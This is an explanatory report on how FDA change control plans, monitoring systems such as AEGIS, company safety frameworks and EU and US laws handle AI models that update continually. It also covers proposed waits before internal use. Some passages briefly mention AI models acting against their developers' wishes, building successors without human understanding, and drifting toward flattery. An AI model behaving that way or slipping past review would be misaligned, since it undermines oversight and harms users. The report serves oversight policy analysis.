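Device regulators have mostly dealt with locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input (Solaiman, 2025, *From Bench to Bedside*). Manufacturers could improve a locked device, but a significant change generally required a new submission. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) report in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* that approval of AI devices has sometimes taken more than a year. During that time, the manufacturer could not use what it had learned from new data.

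In April 2019, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed reviewing some changes in advance. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law covers all types of devices, as the FDA explained in a webinar on its *Final Guidance* (2025). The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three-part structure. Unlike the law, the guidance is not binding.

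### The three parts of a plan

A predetermined change control plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and why. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding an input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer should say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will apply the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

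The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The developers must not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against bio-creep without giving up later improvements. If a new version fails and the cause lies within the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the change. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will keep a test set reliable if they reuse it, and whether they have criteria for rolling back an update.

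The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This is manageable for a short list of planned changes, but much harder for a system whose next change depends on what its users do.

### What a plan does not allow

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The planned changes must also be optional, meaning the device has to be safe and effective without them, according to FDA slides. A manufacturer therefore can't get a device approved by promising that later learning will make it safe and effective.

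The FDA illustrates the limits with a hypothetical program that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If a retrained version meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. In another scenario, the retrained program can also predict instability before it begins, but the manufacturer would need a new submission to claim this ability because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

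If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan or skips the agreed tests, its device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a court order or have the device seized.

The agency will consider plans in which software applies updates automatically, which it calls continuous learning. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those updates and discuss them with its reviewers before applying for authorisation. Murali, Thakor and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, stress that an authorised plan is not general permission for autonomous learning or replacing the model at will. They separate four steps that an automated system could easily merge: noticing a problem, deciding to retrain, testing the new version and authorising its release.

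### One update under a plan: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors often struggle to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. The research team includes Imvaria staff.

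Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, the company trained a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). It combined this network with the original one. The training patients came from the same group as before, and none of them were in the test set. If a patient's clinical measurements are missing, the software uses version 1.

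The test set was the 300 patients on whom the company had validated version 1, 83 of whom had the disease. Surgeons had taken tissue samples from 94.7 per cent of the 300, so the diagnoses were about as certain as possible. Both versions analysed the same scans, and the plan had set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points in advance.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
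|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because the data ruled out a loss of ten points on either measure, but they did not establish that it was better. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. For patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases, so the extra inputs did not help with early disease.

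The margin was also generous. Version 1 had found 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and a loss of ten percentage points would mean missing about eight of those 34. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either version performs with newer scanners. But the test had a clear question, the company had committed to the criteria beforehand, and version 1 was still available. The comparison was published about two years after authorisation.

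### How many devices have a plan

The FDA had granted 1,614 authorisations for AI devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 96 per cent came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Counts of devices with a plan disagree, and the available ones stop at the end of 2024. Carvalho and colleagues found plans for 53 devices, including 15 of the 1,016 authorised AI devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 alone (16.7 per cent). The reviewers presumably searched different records or counted differently. By either count, less than 3 per cent of all AI devices authorised by then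 had a plan, though the second count suggests that plans were becoming fairly common among new devices.

Few if any devices appear to learn continuously. When the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. In October 2026, *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues) still described marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. So far, the scheme has therefore been used for occasional, deliberate updates like Fibresolve's.

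### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

The FDA leaves it to manufacturers to turn a plan into working rules. AEGIS is one attempt to do this in software. In each round, it adds new data to the training set, retrains the model and tests the candidate on a fixed set of patients that it never uses for training. It then makes one of four decisions about the candidate:

- **Reject:** the candidate falls below a safety floor.
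- **Clinical review:** it is above the floor but too close to it, or has lost too much compared with a fixed reference, so people have to examine it.
- **Conditional approval:** it performs well enough, but the incoming data have changed somewhat, so its release requires closer monitoring.
- **Approve:** it passes every check.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on new data or if the data have changed drastically. Without this alarm, a manufacturer might reject a faulty candidate and assume that patients are safe when the version they depend on is also failing.

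Afdideh and colleagues tried the system on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The fixed test set had 4,067 patients. A candidate should go to clinical review if its sensitivity was below 0.708, which is the first model's sensitivity of 0.723 minus a tolerance of 0.015. The safety floor was a sensitivity of 0.65. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how much the new patients' data differed from earlier patients' across 34 features. Scores from 0.30 to 0.70 led to conditional approval, and scores above 0.90 set off the alarm.

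| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Real patients from one hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Real patients from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Clean batch, but training data contaminated with records from the other hospital | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted measurements | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
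| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted measurements and labels | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

In round 7, the candidate was well above the safety floor but went to clinical review because it was 0.021 below the fixed reference, which exists to flag such drops. This drop may have been sampling error. If a tenth of the test patients had sepsis, each sensitivity figure would have a sampling error of about 0.02, although testing both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. A check against a fixed reference can also miss the loss of earlier gains. The round 6 model had reached 0.809, and a candidate at 0.71 would have passed the reference check despite being about 0.10 lower.

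The approval in round 8 is harder to defend. The alarm made sense because the released version failed on the distorted batch, but the new candidate was approved at 0.697, a worse score than that of the candidate that had just gone to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues compared AEGIS with simpler versions of itself. The version without the alarm would have sent this candidate to review too, but the full system defers that check when the alarm is raised. They argue that a risk to the version in use strengthens the case for replacing it. This would be convincing if the candidate had coped better with the distorted data, but its score came from the fixed test set, which contained no such patients.

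In round 10, the candidate missed more than half of the sepsis cases. The released version was failing too, so rolling back to it would not have helped, and a hospital would have had to switch the program off or rely on its staff. The area under the ROC curve fell only slightly, from 0.919 in round 9 to 0.912, so a gate based on this measure alone would have missed the failure.

The thresholds were illustrative, and the researchers engineered several of the data changes to trigger particular decisions. The sepsis rounds therefore show that the rules work as programmed, but not that they would protect patients. In a second trial, the model had to outline tumours on brain scans with real differences between groups of patients. AEGIS compared each candidate's overlap with experts' outlines to that of the last approved version, as well as to a floor of 0.676. The overlap score peaked at 0.742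 in round 7, and AEGIS rejected the next five candidates, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

All five were above the floor and were rejected only because of the comparison with the last approved version. With a tolerance slightly above 0.019, AEGIS would have approved the first, which would then have become the new reference, and the other four would have passed in turn. The score would have fallen by 0.044 in small, approved steps, which would have been a case of bio-creep in real images.

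### How many patients it takes to notice a change

The researchers also tested the drift score on real data without engineering any drift. At each of six batch sizes, they drew 100 batches of patients from the original hospital and 100 from the other one. The ranking figure below is the probability that a batch from the other hospital gets a higher drift score than one from the original hospital.

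| Patients per batch | Ranking | Batches from the other hospital above the 0.30 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

No batch of any size from the original hospital crossed the threshold. From batches of 100 patients upward, the scores separated the two hospitals perfectly, but they were still too low to trigger a response. A lower threshold would have detected this change sooner. The test involved only two hospitals, so it is unknown whether a lower threshold would cause false alarms elsewhere.

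Suppose a small hospital admits 4 patients a day to intensive care and a large one admits 40. Collecting 500 patients would take the small hospital 125 days and the large one 12.5 days. With an update every five hours, the model would go through 600 versions in that time at the small hospital and 60 at the large one. The real wait would be slightly longer, because the model summarises each patient's whole stay in intensive care. Hospitals could pool their data to save time, but a change at one of them would then be harder to see.

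These waits apply to changes in the patients' measurements, which software can detect without knowing who had sepsis. AEGIS does not directly detect changes in how those measurements relate to sepsis. If doctors started treating infections earlier, for instance, the same blood results might no longer predict sepsis, but the drift score could stay at zero. Detecting such a change requires confirmed diagnoses, which take longer to collect.

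### Why incident reports miss gradual decline

The FDA also collects reports of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions, in a database called MAUDE. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, an average of little more than one report per device. The reviewers judged the system insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

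The low number is weak evidence of safety, because gradual decline does not count as an adverse event. Suppose a sepsis program finds 72 of every 100 cases, but only 65 after several updates. At a hospital with 100 cases a year, it would miss 35 instead of 28. Each missed case looks like the ones the program has always missed, and a difference of seven could easily be chance. The decline becomes clear only when somebody combines results from many hospitals, and a database of single incidents doesn't include the number of patients the program got right. Babic and colleagues recommended quarterly reports on drift and stability. A change plan can help because the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events.

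### Too narrow, or too loose?

These plans may be too narrow for a developer who wants a device to learn from experience. According to the FDA Law Blog, the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications, yet much of the appeal of continual learning is that the system learns things nobody planned. A manufacturer can ask to widen its plan, but most changes to a plan need a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

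Even so, a narrow plan covers the most common kind of update, retraining on more data of the same type. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that without such plans, repeated submissions would keep improvements from patients. The restriction also makes advance review possible, because the FDA cannot judge a test for a change that nobody has described.

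Others may find the plans too loose, because the manufacturer runs the tests, interprets the results and releases the update before the FDA has seen any of them. Afdideh and colleagues point out that regulators have not specified which measures should trigger an update or rollback, what thresholds to use, how to detect drift or what records to keep. The FDA answers that it reviews each plan's criteria before authorising it, and that the manufacturer must produce and keep the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted. Setting the same numerical limits for all devices would make little sense anyway, because a missed cancer is more serious than a slightly blurred image.

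Both objections have some merit because they concern different parts of a plan. Fibresolve's update was a single, narrowly defined change, but the margin allowed a substantial loss. Tighter margins and more published results are probably the best remedy, and neither would require shorter lists of permitted changes. Very little evidence yet exists on how well updates made under such plans perform in hospitals, so it is too early to say whether the FDA has struck the right balance.

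### What general-purpose AI could borrow

A chatbot may discuss a contract, a bereavement and a rash within an hour, and many requests have no agreed right answer. Fibresolve, by contrast, has one narrow use, and a tissue sample can usually show whether its answer was right. Nobody can list everything that has to stay the same after a chatbot update. In the FDA's intensive-care example, retraining gave the program an ability that its plan did not cover, and this would happen all the time with a general-purpose model.

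A plan is more realistic for a single, well-defined task of such a product. A developer could specify how it will retrain a coding assistant to complete functions, which hidden tests each version must pass, and how far its score may drop on any of them. The product's other tasks would need their own tests to detect side effects of the retraining. For medical devices built on generative AI, the FDA has said it may require a plan for monitoring performance after release. Such monitoring would help with faults that earlier tests had not covered.

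Some of the rules would be useful even where the right answer is disputed. A developer could commit to comparing each candidate with both the original version and the latest one. It could also adopt a decision like AEGIS's clinical review for candidates that score well but worry the people who have tried them. OpenAI's testers had such worries about the GPT-4o update in April 2025, and a rule agreed in advance would have made it harder for favourable average results to outweigh them. An alarm for the version in use would also suit a chatbot, but it could not rely on changes in users' requests, because those shift with the news.

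Approving a plan in advance removes the wait for a regulator's decision on each update, but gathering the evidence takes just as long.

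## Company policies and laws on when a changed model must be reviewed again

A medical device's approved change plan lists the changes its manufacturer may make without a new review. General-purpose AI models have no such list. Company safety frameworks and a few recent laws set out when these models must be reviewed again, and most use a phrase such as "significantly more capable" or "substantially modified". A model that changes in very small steps may never fit the phrase at any one step, so whether it needs another review can depend on which earlier version reviewers compare it with.

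An assistant that gets new weights every five hours is updated 876 times in six months. If each update raises its score on a test of some dangerous skill by 0.03 per cent, nobody could detect a single step, but together the updates raise the score by 30 per cent. If a rise of 10 per cent counts as significant, reviewers who compare each version with the one before it will never see a significant change. They would see one after 66 days, and another 66 days later, if they compared each version with the last one they examined.

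### Early rules based on compute and time

The first company frameworks set numerical thresholds for testing a model again. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for new tests every three months and after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. OpenAI (2023) planned new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

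Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold rule but allowed six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements to accumulate before a full assessment. The six-month limit would have triggered a review of the imagined assistant, though only at the end of the six months. The fourfold compute rule probably would not have, because small updates use little computation compared with the original training.

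### What the companies' frameworks now require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, instead of one for each release. Between reports, it publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For models used only inside the company, an analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic finds that the risk from misalignment or automated research has increased significantly.

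Comparing a model with those already analysed suits gradual change because small changes add up. But Anthropic decides when the total is significant, and the policy sets no numerical threshold or minimum time for the review. The trigger for public models also depends on capability, so a model that became easier to misuse without becoming more capable could go unexamined until the next regular report. Even that report may describe the models as they were 30 days before publication, and the imagined assistant would have changed another 144 times in those 30 days.

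Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. It must also get one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, requests it, though the company may keep that review private. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" standard a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment.

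OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new frontier models and major changes in how people can use an existing one. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, so a long series of small, expected gains would probably not qualify. This wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for hacking ability.

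The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for another assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, it deals with severe risks such as help with biological weapons. An assistant that gradually became more flattering, or wrote less secure code, would probably not trigger a review under any of the three.

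### European law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to put them through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

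Afdideh and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a substantial modification, and that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's change plans. Suppose a ranking program learns from recruiters' choices every five hours, which adds up to 876 updates in six months. If the documentation covers this learning and its limits, none of the updates needs a new assessment. If the updates go beyond the documented changes, each one may be too small to affect compliance on its own, and the definition of a substantial modification includes no method for judging their combined effect.

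Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring program that ranks women too low leads recruiters to interview fewer women, and learning from the recruiters' choices may then reinforce the program's bias. The requirement applies from the start, however small each update is.

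Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

General-purpose models have had their own rules since August 2025, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a company updates its safety report when a material change undermines its case that a model's risks are acceptable. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It also updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed or are similarly safe.

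The code also has the clearest figure for review time. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's survey of testing practice, the code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. The imagined assistant would change 134 times in those four weeks. If every update needed its own evaluation, 134 evaluations would be running at once, so the developer would have to release less often or evaluate only selected checkpoints.

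### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a report. A company could therefore choose to add up small changes or to compare each update only with the last. The law sets no minimum time for review, and the report may appear on the day of release.

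New York's RAISE Act, enforced from January 2027, is much like California's law but requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), a law professor's essay, argues that such laws treat a model as a finished product. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities while in use. If each user's copy learns separately, there could be at least as many models as users.

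The table applies each rule to the imagined assistant.

| Rule | What prompts a new review | Would the 876 updates prompt one? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: regular report | Three to six months pass | Yes, once or twice |
| Anthropic: extra analysis | A public model is significantly more capable than all those analysed | Yes, once the company judges the total gain significant |
| OpenAI | An incremental update brings an unexpectedly large gain | Perhaps never |
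| Google DeepMind | A later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Depends on the version used for comparison |
| EU code of practice | A material change, or six months for the most capable models | Yes, after six months at the latest, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, if the use is high-risk | An unplanned change affects compliance, or the purpose changes | Not if the updates follow the documentation; otherwise unclear |
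| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company releases a substantially modified version | Depends on how the company defines this |

Only the rules that require review on a fixed schedule are certain to apply without someone first deciding that the model has changed enough. But a scheduled review can come months after a harmful change, and these rules don't delay updates in the meantime.

### A fixed wait before a model helps build the next

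In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined possible laws for the companies with the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. AI companies have long used models for routine parts of this work, such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei does not want to ban that. Amodei worries about a model building its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor then doing the same. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei thinks models may soon be able to do this. The broader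 reason for slowing down, given in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to let risk prevention keep up with capabilities.

As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

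The 14-day promise differs from a wait before an update reaches users, since Anthropic could keep it and still release a model to the public on the first day. A company that holds a model back from the public can also use it for its own research straight away. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can catch up.

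Some researchers think a wait before internal use matters more than a wait before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can be misused, be stolen or act against its developer's wishes before any customer has access to it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless companies also delay development and internal use. But a wait before internal use would do little to protect customers from a bad update to a coding assistant that learns from them.

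### Critics who want a longer wait

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. If a model that nobody can control is six generations away, the waits add up to only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that fears its work may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

Two forecasts also suggest that a waiting period would have a modest effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect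 is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both forecasts rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

These forecasts estimate how much the wait would delay advanced AI. The wait might help reviewers more than the forecasts suggest, even if it hardly slows progress elsewhere, because 60 days is long enough to run most of the evaluations in the EU code. However, Amodei's proposal sets when a company may use a model for research, so the wait helps review only if somebody tests the model during that time.

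Lifland generously assumes in the estimate that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A rule limited to models with "significantly greater" capabilities might never apply to the imagined assistant, depending on what each update is compared with. A 60-day wait for every update would leave researchers using a version 288 updates behind the newest one.

### Adding up small changes

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that deals with this directly. A family of models comes under the rule as soon as any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Small steps therefore add up, and a developer who wrongly claims that a model is exempt pays a penalty. The process has four steps:

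1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short code computed from the exact weights.
2. For a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
3. Training continues in the meantime, and later checkpoints start their own waits.
4. At the end of the period, the developer may put the checkpoint to wider use inside the company.

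The hash lets the auditor confirm later that the company is still using the tested weights. It does not show how much two checkpoints differ, because even a tiny change in the weights produces a completely different hash. To judge the size of the difference, the auditor would need test results or a measure of changed behaviour.

annawang considered stopping the training of the next checkpoint during the wait as well, but decided against it. Developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in training methods would pile up and arrive all at once later. As in a staged rollout, new versions would meanwhile keep building on one that nobody has finished reviewing, 48 of them during a 10-day wait.

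The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a continuously learning model has no natural point at which it becomes a new version. Regulators could set one using the drift bounds Barez suggested, which rely on a technical measure of how far a model has changed. Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and a model could do serious damage without exceeding it if the measure left out the relevant behaviour.

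### Logs and access for outside evaluators

Barez also suggested keeping update logs. A useful entry would include the checkpoint's hash, the version it was trained from, the data source, the test results and the approver's name. The log for one shared model would have 876 entries after six months. If a million users each had a copy that learned once a day, there would be over 180 million entries in the same period, many containing private information. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns.

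Anthropic's policy is broader. The company promises to log all critical AI-development work and to use AI to search the logs for security threats and for training that departs from its published principles. The plan covers Anthropic's own development process, and the summary does not set a log format that outside investigators could expect.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks outside evaluators would need continuing access to the current weights, the training data and information on how the updates work. It also suggests continuous certification, in which regulators follow changes in real time instead of approving a model once. Amodei wants the law to place evaluators inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI also recommend monitoring after release,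 but say much will depend on how companies implement continual learning.

### The case against compulsory waits

A compulsory wait, like a staged rollout, can delay repairs, although the developer can often restore an earlier version that has already passed review. When that would not help, annawang suggests that an auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, subject to later confirmation by a public body. This exception, like the emergency path for rollouts, would have to stay narrow.

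Competition is a stronger objection. Amodei recommends at least 60 days but has committed Anthropic to 14, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor.

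A law that applied to every American developer would remove much of this pressure at home but not from abroad. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland doubts that this lead is long enough for the years of caution that superintelligence would require, and wants an international agreement. That disagreement matters less for a four-week review. If learning continues while versions wait for review, the public version stays four weeks behind the newest one, however many updates there are. However, users' feedback also concerns a version four weeks old, which makes it less useful for training.

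Companies may also object to the paperwork. Reviewing every five-hour update separately would be unreasonable, and Anthropic's policy suggests that one analysis could cover a broad group of similar models. This is sensible, but regulators would have to decide when a model has changed too much to stay in its group. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would involve, and warns that until someone does, policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed version.

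Another option is liability, which would make companies pay for the harm their updates cause but let them choose when to review those updates. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation and thinks neither is enough alone. Continual learning makes it harder to decide who should pay. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use teaches a model to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change unintentionally, a software company had adapted the model for insurers, and the original developer had taken effective precautions against discrimination.

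### What companies have actually done

Some promises have led to visible action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use. Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These steps are good evidence that outsiders are getting more access, but not yet that their concerns can delay an update.

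METR received access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, and worked on it for about three weeks. According to miclchen, this was apparently the longest documented access among recent models. The four weeks match the 20 business days in the EU code, so the code's figure is achievable, but evaluators seem to have had less time with other releases. GPT-5 was a separate release, and nobody has reported giving outside evaluators four weeks with an update from a system that changes every few hours.

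Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on 30 November 2026, so there is no record yet of how it works in practice. The company has also promised that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. That check will not cover whether the company's judgements were right, including its judgement that a model was not significantly more capable.

Outsiders can't check such a judgement if the standard behind it is secret. The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* makes this complaint about OpenAI. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at a critical level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, and a company committee reviews the decision to resume. The post argues that even if the committee followed the process perfectly, the public would learn nothing, because OpenAI has never published the standard it applies.
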